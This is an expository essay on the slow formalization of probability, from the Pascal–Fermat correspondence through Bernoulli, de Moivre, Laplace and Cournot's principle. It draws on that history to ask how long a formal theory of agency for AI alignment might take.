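# What the slow formalization of probability suggests about timelines for formalizing agency

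## What does it mean to formalize a concept?

Probability theory is the mathematics of chance and degrees of belief. Its calculations go back to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about gambling problems. Its standard axioms appeared 279 years later, in a 1933 book by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Some researchers now hope for a comparable theory of agents, meaning systems that choose actions based on beliefs and goals. Such a theory would cover how an agent should decide, how it can reason about a world that contains it, and what it means for an agent to accept correction. The slow development of probability theory raises the question of how long a theory of agency might take.

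Formalizing a concept means, roughly, replacing an informal notion with exact definitions and rules from which people can prove results. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement an explication, and *D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, describes his standards for it. The new concept should be more exact than the old one, similar enough to serve the same purposes, fruitful in further theory and, other things being equal, simple. These are all matters of degree, and some similarity can be given up for fruitfulness. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday concept had included them, because the narrower concept was more useful in biology.

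An explication can also show that a word has two meanings. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis more likely than before, or that it makes the hypothesis likely overall. A test result that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 5 to 30 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the first sense. Carnap separated the two senses and so removed a paradox that came from mixing them. "Agent" may well be ambiguous in the same way.

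Peter Strawson objected that explication would only "change the subject", because the philosopher's original puzzle was about the old concept. Carnap replied that many such puzzles exist only because ordinary language is imprecise. Whoever is right, Carnapian explication allows several replacements for a concept to coexist, with none uniquely correct. We therefore have to judge a definition of agency by what people can do with it, rather than by whether it matches a true definition.

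### Three milestones on one die

People use "formalized" for at least three different achievements in the history of probability, and the example of a single die roll is enough to distinguish them.

Probability had a working calculus, a set of agreed rules that give right answers to standard problems, before it had settled foundations. The classical rules assume equally likely cases and define the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the total number of cases. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces this definition to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718. De Moivre derived from it the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, which answer less obvious questions, such as the probability that a roll is odd or below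 four. Each of those has probability 3/6, but adding them counts the faces 1 and 3 twice, because both are odd and below four. Subtracting 2/6 gives 4/6.

The definition of probability as a ratio of equally likely cases gives the wrong answer for a loaded die, whose six faces are not equally likely. Critics found the definition circular even for a fair die, because "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable", which assumes the concept being defined.

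An axiom system is a short list of explicit assumptions from which the whole theory follows. For one die, Kolmogorov's system has three assumptions. No event has a negative probability. The probability that some face comes up is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The assumptions no longer mention equally likely cases. If the loaded die shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten, these probabilities satisfy the assumptions just as well as six equal shares do, and the same theorems apply. The probability of an even number is then 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2, or 7/10, and the probability of "odd or below four" is 3/10 + 3/10 − 2/10, or 4/10.

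The axioms of probability assign 1 to the certain event and 0 to the impossible event but leave all other initial assignments open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. They also apply to things other than chance. If six posters together cover a wall without overlapping, the fraction of the wall under each poster obeys the same axioms.

Formalizing a concept requires an agreed interpretation, a shared account of what the formal terms refer to in the world. For example, the statement that the probability of a six is 1/6 may describe a physical feature of the die, which shows up in how often sixes occur over many rolls. It may also describe how confident a particular person is, or how strongly the evidence supports a six, whatever anybody thinks. These readings can give different probabilities. Once a player has rolled the die under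 a cup, the outcome is settled, and on most physical readings the probability of a six is now either 0 or 1. But if the player has not looked, they can still reasonably assign a six a probability of 1/6.

Probability has never reached this last milestone. Philosophers still dispute which of the three concepts make sense and whether one of them is basic, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no universal agreement on the best axioms either. In a letter that Shafer and Vovk quote, Kolmogorov agreed that an axiomatization should come with "an analysis of its real meaning", though he devoted only two pages of his book to that analysis.

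Probability was already formal in 1800 if a working calculus is enough, but not if formalization requires axioms. Today it has both, but still no agreed interpretation. Someone who expects agency to take "as long as probability" might therefore mean about sixty years, counting until Bernoulli and de Moivre wrote down the classical definition, or 279 years, counting until the axioms. If they require an agreed interpretation, the wait has not ended.

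### Agents outside and inside the world

Theorists usually write an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theory is the study of which action an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, and the usual answer is the one with the highest expected utility.

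The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose a dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to the walker, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with the umbrella is worth 7 in any weather. If the walker puts the probability of rain at 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it is worth 7, so the walker should take it. If the probability is only 0.2, leaving it at home is worth 8, so the walker should leave it. The two options are equally good at 0.3. An observer who knows these utilities can therefore learn about the walker's beliefs from the choice, because a walker who maximizes expected utility and takes the umbrella must put the probability of rain at 0.3 or more.

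The calculation assumes that somebody has already listed the available actions, the possible weathers and the result of each combination, and that the walker does not have to predict their own deliberation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates what this leaves out with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing the screen and pressing the buttons. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full and accurate model of it. Her decision is also part of the world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks what would happen if she took another. She can also change herself, for better or worse, because she is made of the same kind of parts as everything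 around her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and find that the best current theories of rational choice assume agents of this kind. All real agents, human or artificial, are like Emmy, and embedded agency is the problem of describing them.

### What agent foundations is for

Agent foundations is the field that seeks a mathematical theory of agents for use in AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an influential early statement of its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued that anyone who wants justified confidence in a very capable system must know precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve, and precisely why this practical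 system should be expected to solve it. They thought that work on the first requirement could begin at once, but that work on the second had to wait until smarter-than-human systems existed.

Testing would not be enough, because a test can leave out features that turn out to matter. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution, so testing in simulation would not have revealed it.

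They modeled the theory they wanted on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who has the idea knows what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Their second example is probability. One might ask a powerful machine to find better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Delegating the search for "good ways to revise how confident you are" would have been much harder before anybody understood probability theory. Their further claim, that theory has to come before use in safety-critical work, is separate and more contestable.

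Some researchers in the field don't put the safety application first. Demski and Garrabrant present embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle and compare the work to science rather than engineering, though they think future developers would be badly placed if they built powerful systems using today's confused concepts. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the daily work as trying to understand a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, and adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. The field is therefore at a very early stage, before most of its definitions are in place.

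### A finishing line for the forecast

A forecast of when agency will be formalized needs a target that people can check even if they disagree about agency. A reasonable target is the point when researchers agree on the definitions, their theorems apply to real systems, and people outside the founding group use the theory.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers a four-part working definition, built around elements such as goals and memory, but describes it only as a conceptual decomposition. A rigorous formal model remains "an important research goal in its own right". In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks, as a discussion question, whether agency is a good abstraction at all and, if so, what it means.

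*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, compares two formal accounts of agency. Economists treat an agent as a maximizer of expected utility. Some theoretical neuroscientists treat it as a predictor whose goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. An agent that "predicts" a body temperature of 37°C in this sense finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. If g(x) is the probability that the goal distribution gives to an observation x, then setting the utility of x equal to log g(x) turns one part of the predictor's objective into ordinary expected utility. The other part rewards the agent for gaining information for its own sake, and the economists' account has no equivalent. Researchers could therefore reach agreement without settling on a single definition, by proving that two definitions are equivalent or stating exactly where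 they differ.

For theorems to carry over to a real system, an engineer must be able to check their assumptions against it. A result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, gives an idea of how close we are to doing this. It generalizes the umbrella trick of varying the conditions an agent faces, noting where its choice switches, and solving for the beliefs that would make it switch there. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent performs nearly optimally under each of a large family of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the world that matters to its utility. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because if it were wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would keep chilling a room that was already too cold.

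The assumptions are demanding. The observer knows the agent's utilities, the agent learns which change is in force, and its decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its score depends on. The method also needs unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy, and Levine lists a version for a finite number of observed actions as an open problem. Inspired by a later theorem in the same line, Nayebi (2026) asks in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* what an agent must have inside it to perform well. That is the right kind of question for this condition, since older results showed only that an internal model of the environment is sufficient for optimal behaviour.

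Some people in agent foundations would object to this condition. Altair thinks present AI models don't display the relevant phenomenon, so experiments on them would be useless. In a long reply to the essay, one critic asks why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous systems if it doesn't cover humans or existing models. For forecasting, the critic seems right, because a theory that applies only to systems nobody has built can't be checked yet. There is also now more to check a theory against. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours.

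The condition about outside users is there because a small group can easily agree on definitions that nobody else needs. Outsiders have begun to take up the problem, but they are still some way from relying on a shared theory. For example, the founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, come from cryptography and other fields. They want to define AI safety concepts precisely and build mechanisms on those definitions, as cryptographers did with notions that once seemed equally vague.

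Probability met these conditions well before 1933. Textbooks shared the classical definition from the eighteenth century onward, and Bernoulli's theorem connected probabilities with the frequencies people observe. In the 1870s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used improbability to explain why processes such as the spread of heat do not run backwards. He did this without axioms or a consensus on what "equally likely" meant. By this standard, formalizing probability took at most about 220 years, and a theory of agency does not need an agreed interpretation, which probability still lacks.

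## How did gambling problems become a calculus of chance?

People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out chances systematically. In *Twenty Years After*, a set of slides on the history of chance, Zabell notes that the ancients widely used random devices in games, divination and jury selection, yet had no calculus of probability.

The arithmetic of chance began with dice. The thirteenth-century Latin poem *De Vetula*, which *How and Why Did Probability Theory Come About?* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) attributes to Richard de Fournival, considers how three dice can fall. There are 56 combinations of faces but 216 ways of producing them, because three different faces can land in six ways, while a triple such as 3-3-3 can land in only one. The Italian physician and gambler Gerolamo Cardano went further in his *Book on Games of Chance*, reasoning from equally likely outcomes and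 multiplying chances for independent events. *Bernoulli's Ars Conjectandi and Its Pedagogical Implications* (Izmirli) dates Cardano's book to 1525, but it was not printed until 1663, after his death and too late to start the calculus of chance.

In the early seventeenth century Galileo wrote a note on a puzzle that gamblers had noticed. With three dice, a total of 10 comes up slightly more often than a total of 9, although six combinations of faces produce each. Galileo explained the difference by counting the ways the three separate dice can land to make each combination. One of the six combinations for 9 is the triple 3-3-3, which can land in only one way, and 10 has no triple. Of the 216 ways three dice can land, 25 make 9 and 27 make 10. Counts like these could show whether a bet was fair, but nobody yet had an exact account of how they related to the frequencies gamblers saw.

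### The interrupted match

A general method came from a problem about dividing money. Two players each stake 32 pistoles (gold coins) on a match, and the first to win three games takes it all. Each is equally likely to win any game. They have to stop when the score is 2–1. How should they divide the 64 pistoles?

Luca Pacioli, who printed a version of this "problem of points" in 1494, divided the stakes in proportion to the games already won. The leader would get two thirds of the pot, or 42⅔ pistoles. In 1556 Niccolò Tartaglia objected that under this rule a player who had won the only game so far would take everything, even in a very long match. He proposed instead that the leader recover his own stake and take a fraction of his opponent's stake equal to his lead divided by the length of the match. He was not confident in this rule either, and thought the question was for a judge rather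 than a mathematician. Both men looked at the games already played, but the correct division depends on the games each player still needs to win.

Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat took up the problem in 1654, after the Chevalier de Méré, a man of letters, put it to Pascal. Fermat's letter setting out his method is lost, but Pascal restates the method in their *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*. If A leads B 2–1, two more games are certain to settle the match. Those games can go AA, AB, BA or BB, all equally likely. B wins the match only with BB, so A has three chances in four and should get 48 pistoles, leaving 16 for B.

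Pascal thought listing the combinations took too much work. If both players still needed eight games, the list would have 32,768 entries. His own method works backwards from the end of the match. Suppose A leads 2–1 and they play one more game. If A wins, he gets all 64 pistoles. If he loses, the score is 2–2 and each player takes back 32. A is therefore sure of 32 pistoles, and because each player has an equal chance of winning the other 32, they should split them. That again gives A 48. If A leads 2–0, winning the next game would give him 64 and losing it would bring the score to 2–1, where his share is 48, so he should get 56, halfway between the two. If he leads 1–0, the next game would bring the score to 2–0, where his share is 56, or 1–1, where it is 32, so he should get 44.

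The leader's share of the 64 pistoles under the three rules is as follows.

| Score | Pacioli | Tartaglia | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 42⅔ | 42⅔ | 48 |
| 2–0 | 64 | 53⅓ | 56 |
| 1–0 | 64 | 42⅔ | 44 |

At 1–0, Tartaglia's rule comes within two pistoles of the right answer, but he had no way to show whether it was right. Pascal and Fermat reached the same number by two independent arguments, and Pascal wrote with delight that the truth was evidently the same in Toulouse as in Paris.

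Pascal's colleague Gilles de Roberval objected that Fermat's list includes games nobody would play. A wins the match if he takes the next game, so AA and AB describe a match that continues after it is over. Roberval did not see how a fair division could depend on imaginary games. Pascal answered that the players lose nothing by agreeing to play both games regardless. If A wins the first, the second cannot take the match away from him. The real match and the imagined one always have the same winner, so a fair division of one is a fair division of the other. The extra games make the listed cases equally likely. Someone who left them out and counted A, BA and BB as three equal cases would give A only two thirds of the stakes, although A wins in the first game half the time.

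Pascal made a mistake when he extended Fermat's method to three players. Suppose A needs one more game and B and C need two each. Three games are certain to settle the match, which gives 27 possible sequences. Pascal thought that both A and C would reach their targets in the sequence ACC, so Fermat's method would have to split the pot between them. This gave A, B and C shares of 16, 5½ and 5½ out of 27, whereas Pascal's own backward method gave 17, 5 and 5. Fermat replied that A wins ACC after the first game, so C's later wins don't count. To satisfy Roberval, he also calculated A's share without including games played after the match was decided. A wins in one game with probability 1/3, in exactly two with probability 2/9 and in exactly three with probability 2/27, for a total of 17/27. Pascal wrote back that he was entirely satisfied.

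Another of de Méré's difficulties was about scaling. A bet on at least one six in four throws of a die is favourable, by 671 chances to 625. A double six with two dice is one of 36 cases instead of one of six, so he expected that six times as many throws, 24, would make a bet on a double six favourable. The probability is only about 0.491. In *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, another translation of the letters, Pascal reports de Méré's haughty conclusion that "arithmetic was demented". Chances do not add up over repeated throws, because several throws may succeed. The correct method is to multiply the chances of failing and subtract the result from one, which gives 1 − (35/36)²⁴ for 24 throws. A player needs 25 throws to pass one half.

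### From fair shares to a general theory

Pascal and Fermat did not publish. Christiaan Huygens heard about the problems but not the methods when he visited Paris in 1655, according to Singpurwalla and Lai, and had to work out his own. His short treatise of 1657, the first published book on the subject, generalized Pascal's step of taking the halfway value. If a player has p chances of getting a sum a and q equally easy chances of getting b, the player's position is worth (pa + qb)/(p + q). For the leader at 2–1 that is (64 + 32)/2, or 48. Expected utility descends from this "expectation". People could calculate what a gamble was worth before they treated probability as a quantity of its own. The Latin translation of Huygens's book established the term "expectation" in mathematics but gave no name to probability itself, according to Leiden University's *A short history of probability and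 statistics*.

Jacob Bernoulli, a professor of mathematics in Basel, reprinted Huygens's treatise with long commentaries as the opening part of his *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing). He wanted to extend the theory from games to civil life. According to *The difficult birth of stochastics* (Mattmüller, 2014), he did most of the research between 1684 and 1690, but the book was not printed until 1713, eight years after his death. The chapters on civil, moral and economic applications were still missing.

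In the part of the book now translated as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), Bernoulli observed that cases can be counted almost nowhere outside gambling. Dice makers take care that all six faces come up equally easily, but nobody can count the diseases that might kill a person, or say how much more easily plague kills than rabies. He proposed estimating the ratio of cases from experience instead. If 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a certain Titius died within ten years, we may conclude that there are twice as many cases in which Titius dies in that period as cases in which he survives it.

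Bernoulli thought that even the most stupid person knows by instinct that more observations make an estimate of a ratio safer. He wanted to know whether enough observations could make us as certain as we like of having found the true ratio, or whether our certainty could never exceed some limit, such as three quarters.

He proved that there is no ceiling. Imagine an urn with 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, from which someone draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. The true proportion of white, p, is 3/5. Let X be the number of white pebbles in n draws. In the modern notation of Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, Bernoulli showed that for any margin ε and any odds c, however demanding, the draws can continue until

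P(|X/n − p| > ε) < 1/(c + 1).

The margin is essential. Bernoulli warned his readers that as the draws go on, the chance of drawing white and black in a ratio of exactly 3 to 2 shrinks, even though the chance of coming close to that ratio grows.

Bernoulli also calculated that, if the true proportion was 60 per cent, 25,550 draws would be enough to give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the observed proportion would lie between 58 and 62 per cent. Odds of 10,000 to 1 required 31,258 draws, and each further tenfold increase in the odds required another 5,708.

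The number is so large mainly because Bernoulli was proving a guarantee and used loose bounds at each step. The probability of drawing a given number of white pebbles peaks at the expected count and falls on both sides. He compared the counts near the peak with those outside the margin. In his example, the ratio of the peak probability to the probability at one edge of the margin is a product of 511 factors, all greater than 1. The first 211 factors are each at least 21/20, and their product already exceeds the 29,000 that his argument required, so he ignored the other 300. He had also set the requirement of 29,000 too high, by treating the remote counts as if they were as probable as those just outside the margin. Seneta finds by computer that 6,491 draws are enough, about a quarter of Bernoulli's figure. That is still a large number because the margin is narrow and the required odds are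 high.

Bernoulli used "moral certainty" to mean a probability high enough to count as certain in practice. He did not think mathematics could fix the threshold and, as *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) recounts, wanted the magistrates to set definite limits. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who corresponded with him about the project, doubted that observations could provide moral certainty at all. In the book, Bernoulli answered the objection that new diseases keep appearing, so the urn's contents change. He replied that we then have to make new observations, just as we would if someone were changing the pebbles. Sheynin (2018), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, finds Leibniz's arguments "hardly convincing", but the objection about changing conditions is fair, because Bernoulli's theorem assumes a fixed proportion and his reply does not explain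 how anyone would know when it had changed.

Bernoulli's theorem predicts observations from a known proportion, but a doctor has the observations and wants to know the proportion. Bernoulli wrongly believed he had dealt with both problems, and so did Abraham de Moivre after him. Thomas Bayes treated the second as a separate problem in an essay published in 1763.

De Moivre gave the subject its standard rules in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1718). Under his multiplication rule, as Shafer and Vovk set it out, the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second if the first happens. The rule clarifies an error by Pascal that Fermat had corrected. Before a player starts throwing a die, the probability that the first six will come on the fourth throw is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/6, or 125/1296. Once three throws have failed, the probability of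 a six on the fourth is 1/6, but Pascal had used 125/1296.

In 1733 de Moivre privately circulated a much sharper version of Bernoulli's result. He complained that the Bernoullis had found only "very wide limits" for the sums they needed, and he approximated the sums with what is now called the normal curve. In n draws from an urn where a fraction p of the pebbles are white, the number of white pebbles drawn typically differs from its expected value by about √(np(1 − p)). For 6,500 draws from Bernoulli's urn that is about 39 pebbles, while a margin of 1/50 allows 130, or 3.3 times as many. Under the normal curve, the odds against a larger deviation are about 1,000 to 1. The formula also implies that halving the margin at the same odds takes four times as many draws.

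### Mistakes on two dice and two coins

By then the calculus gave right answers to hard problems, but very able people still got easy ones wrong. Leibniz believed that two dice were as likely to total 12 as 11, since 12 needs two sixes and 11 needs a five and a six. *Classic Problems of Probability* (Gorroochurn, 2012) explains that the five can be on either die, so 11 has probability 2/36 and 12 only 1/36. *De Vetula* had drawn this distinction four centuries earlier, and it had solved Galileo's puzzle.

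In 1754 Jean d'Alembert, one of the leading mathematicians in France, miscalculated the chance of getting heads at least once in two tosses of a coin. In *Croix ou Pile*, his *Encyclopédie* article on heads or tails, he acknowledged that every author counted four combinations, three of them favourable, which gives 3/4. He objected that the game stops if the first toss is heads. That leaves heads, tails-heads and tails-tails, so he put the probability at 2/3.

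This is the interrupted match again, with A needing one more win and two games to go. D'Alembert had struck out the unplayed game and counted the remaining outcomes as equally likely. Pascal's answer to Roberval, in print since 1679, applies word for word to his argument. D'Alembert was open about the disagreement, and in *Gageure*, a later article on wagers, he printed what he called "very good objections" from the Genevan professor Louis Necker. An experiment could also have settled the matter. In 400 rounds of two tosses, the usual rule predicts at least one head in about 300 rounds and d'Alembert's predicts it in about 267, while chance typically shifts the count by only about nine either way.

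Leibniz and d'Alembert could both divide favourable cases by all cases, but they disagreed with other people about what to count as a case, which the definition of probability did not specify.

### Why did it take until 1654?

Earlier scholars had dice and could have done the mathematics in the Pascal–Fermat letters, but the philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the concept of probability was missing until about 1660. *The History of Emergences* (Daston 2007), a review of the book's second edition, lays out his argument. A "probable" opinion used to be one that respected authorities approved, and only people could supply evidence, as witnesses or as learned authors. Then physicians, alchemists and others who could not hope for strict proof began to read natural signs as a kind of testimony written into things by God. That produced the idea that one thing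 could be evidence for another, to a greater or lesser degree. Since a sign can be right more or less often, the new concept joined degrees of belief to frequencies from the start. Hacking accepted that sailors had always read the morning sky, but he thought they had lacked the concept of what they were doing.

Historians have found much of this concept in earlier sources. In *On the emergence of probability* (1979), Garber and Zabell found the same idea of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. Hacking acknowledged in 2006 that their case was strong, but he did not abandon his own. James Franklin's history *The Science of Conjecture* (2001) traces moral certainty, which Bernoulli wanted to express as a number, back to about 1400. Some of the mathematics is also older. Singpurwalla and Lai report Glenn Shafer's finding that two Italian abacus masters, teachers of commercial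 arithmetic, solved the problem of points in the 1400s.

The critics seem to be right about the ingredients, but Hacking's date holds up better as the time when people combined them. The closing chapters of the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, apply elements of the new calculus to history, medicine and miracles, and Bernoulli credited that book with suggesting some of his ideas. Part of the delay also came from results not circulating. Cardano's manuscript remained unprinted, and Pacioli and Tartaglia got the problem wrong even though the abacus masters had already solved it. After 1657 there was a book that anybody could build on, and Bernoulli built on it directly.

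The dispute affects where a comparison with agency should start. If Hacking is right, the informal concept of probability did not exist in 1500, so there was nothing yet to formalize, and 1654 is a natural starting point. If his critics are right, people had the concept for many centuries before they could calculate with it. People already have an informal concept of an agent, so on the critics' view the comparison should also include the slow centuries before Pascal.

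## Why did probability go without axioms for two centuries?

By 1718 mathematicians had a definition of probability, and they used it in place of axioms for the next two centuries. Axioms are useful mainly for deriving rules, and de Moivre could already derive the rules of probability from the definition by counting cases.

Suppose there are N equally likely cases, of which a favour event A and b favour event B. If no case favours both, a + b cases favour one or the other, so the probability of A or B is (a + b)/N = a/N + b/N, which is the addition rule. For example, if someone draws two cards in turn from a 32-card piquet pack, there are 32 × 31 = 992 equally likely ordered pairs. The first card is an ace in 124 of them and a king in another 124, so the probability that it is an ace or a king is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

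For the multiplication rule, let c be the number of cases that favour both A and B. Then c/N = a/N × c/a. Once A has happened, only a cases remain, and c of them favour B, so c/a is the probability of B if A happens. Both cards are aces in 12 of the 992 pairs, or 3/248, and the rule gives the same answer, 1/8 × 3/31 = 3/248.

Textbooks by Henri Poincaré in France and Andrei Markov in Russia still used these proofs around 1900 (Shafer and Vovk, 2018, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*). Readers who accepted the definition also had to assume, though this is easy to miss, that the cases remaining after A happens are still equally likely.

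The definition also covers repeated trials. If one trial has k equally likely outcomes, n trials have kⁿ possible sequences. Treating these as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/kⁿ, the product of the separate probabilities. Kolmogorov's framework does not yield this product rule, so anyone who applies the framework to repeated experiments has to add the rule separately, as Galvan (2024) explains in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*.

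### Is the definition circular?

The best-known version of the definition comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of a work that grew out of a 1795 lecture, he calls cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about them. This wording may still be circular, because being equally undecided between two cases seems to be the same as giving them equal probabilities.

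Defenders later appealed to what John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally probable if no evidence favours one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that this may only postpone the problem. We almost always have some evidence; we know a good deal about coins, for example. If the principle instead applies when the evidence is balanced, it is hard to see how to weigh that evidence without using probabilities.

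Laplace called the choice of cases one of the most delicate points of the theory. He told readers to handle unequal cases by working out the possibility of each and adding up the possibilities of the favourable ones. This is sensible for a loaded die, but it abandons his definition of probability, which requires equally possible cases.

Shafer and Vovk think the classical theory can be defended, because its mathematics takes only a few words to explain and a separate principle can connect it to the world. In 1922 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard argued that the perfect equivalence of cases is a mathematical assumption nobody can verify. In his example, someone throws a cup of sand into the air, and one grain may be slightly more likely than another to land first. But the chance that any particular grain lands first is negligible either way, and we use only that conclusion.

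This seems a good defence of the mathematics, but it makes "equally likely" an undefined term, like "point" in geometry, so the definition no longer explains what probability is. On this reading, the classical theory was already close to a small axiom system, with its main axiom written as a definition.

### Annuities, planets and gases

People soon put the calculus to practical use. A life annuity pays its holder a fixed sum every year until death, so a fair price depends on how long the holder is likely to live. De Moivre simplified the problem by treating every year up to the age of 86 as equally likely to be a person's last. Someone aged 50 has 36 such years left, so their probability of living another ten is 26/36. A promise to pay them £100 in ten years, if they are alive, is worth about £72 before interest. The assumption is false, but it was close enough to the mortality tables of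 the day to be useful. In the preface to his book, de Moivre offered practical rules to readers who knew only common arithmetic and let them take the proofs on trust. From 1762 the Equitable society in London sold life insurance at premiums that its founders had calculated from mortality tables.

Astronomers used probability to handle measurement errors. If single measurements of a star's position are typically wrong by two seconds of arc, and the errors are independent, the average of 16 measurements is typically wrong by 2/√16, or half a second. Laplace used such methods to offer odds of 11,000 to 1 that an estimate of Saturn's mass, 1/3,512 of the Sun's, was within one per cent of the truth. The estimate is within one per cent of the modern figure, about 1/3,498.

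He also developed inverse probability, which reasons from observations back to their causes. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and m draws, each followed by putting the ball back, have all been white. Laplace treated every proportion p of white balls as equally likely beforehand and then weighted each by pᵐ, the probability that it would produce those draws. The probability that the next ball is white is then

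∫pᵐ⁺¹dp / ∫pᵐdp = (m + 1)/(m + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After ten white balls it is 11/12. Laplace applied the same formula to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Boltzmann used probability to explain irreversible processes. For example, a gas spreads through a box and never gathers again in one half, although the laws of mechanics allow it to. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the probability that 100 molecules are all in the left half is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰, and a real gas has vastly more molecules.

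Axioms would not have helped insurers or astronomers much, because insurers could compare their calculations with deaths and astronomers could compare theirs with later observations. Disagreements among experts were usually about starting assumptions, and axioms would not have settled those. Kolmogorov's axioms, for example, are compatible with de Moivre's assumption about ages at death and with every rival mortality table. As late as 1925, Maurice Fréchet, whose work on integration Kolmogorov later built on, argued in a lecture that people had put too much emphasis on axioms in geometry, mechanics and probability.

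### Can we treat the very improbable as impossible?

Boltzmann's explanation depends on a step outside the probability calculus. He concluded that we will not see an event whose probability is tiny. Bernoulli had taken the same step with his "moral certainty", and in 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 9,999 chances in 10,000 as the threshold. Later authors called the idea Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. The principle is that an event of very small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen.

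Cournot's own example, in an 1843 book, was a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. He also made the much stronger claim that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out such events.

Together with Bernoulli's theorem, the principle lets us use frequencies to test probabilities as well as to measure them. We can treat Bernoulli's whole series of draws from the urn as a single trial. A result outside his margin is then an improbable event we picked out in advance, so by the principle we predict that it will not happen. If it does, we have grounds to reject the proportion of white pebbles we assumed.

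The French probabilists of the early twentieth century accepted the principle. Émile Borel eventually set thresholds for it, calling a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Paul Lévy argued in 1925 that equally likely cases are enough for the mathematics but yield only subjective probabilities, and that the idea of a very unlikely event gives the results practical meaning. In Russia, Markov wrote in his textbook that in practice we have to treat events with probabilities close to one as certain.

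The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov preferred a weaker form, in which improbable events happen only rarely over many trials. This form is easier to believe but supports weaker conclusions. It implies that frequencies are usually close to probabilities, so someone with a single series of observations still has to assume that this is true of their series.

In Germany the philosopher Johannes von Kries rejected the whole approach in 1886. He accepted Bernoulli's theorem, but thought it showed only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and not what will actually happen. He thought Cournot's principle repeated d'Alembert's mistake of declaring a run of a hundred heads physically impossible. In his influential 1903 textbook, Emanuel Czuber agreed that an event can still happen however small its probability.

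Von Kries wanted to base objective probabilities on the physical origins of the cases. For a die, each face must result from an equal share of the possible ways of throwing it, and the shares must stay equal when we trace the circumstances further back. Nothing else may affect what we expect. According to Shafer and Vovk, the proposal did not last because no one knew how to use it.

They also suggest that the dispute can look like a quibble about words, since both sides act as if the improbable event will not happen. Von Kries was literally right, because improbable events do happen. But without some rule like Cournot's, no observation could count against a probability, and ten thousand heads in a row would be no reason to doubt that a coin is fair.

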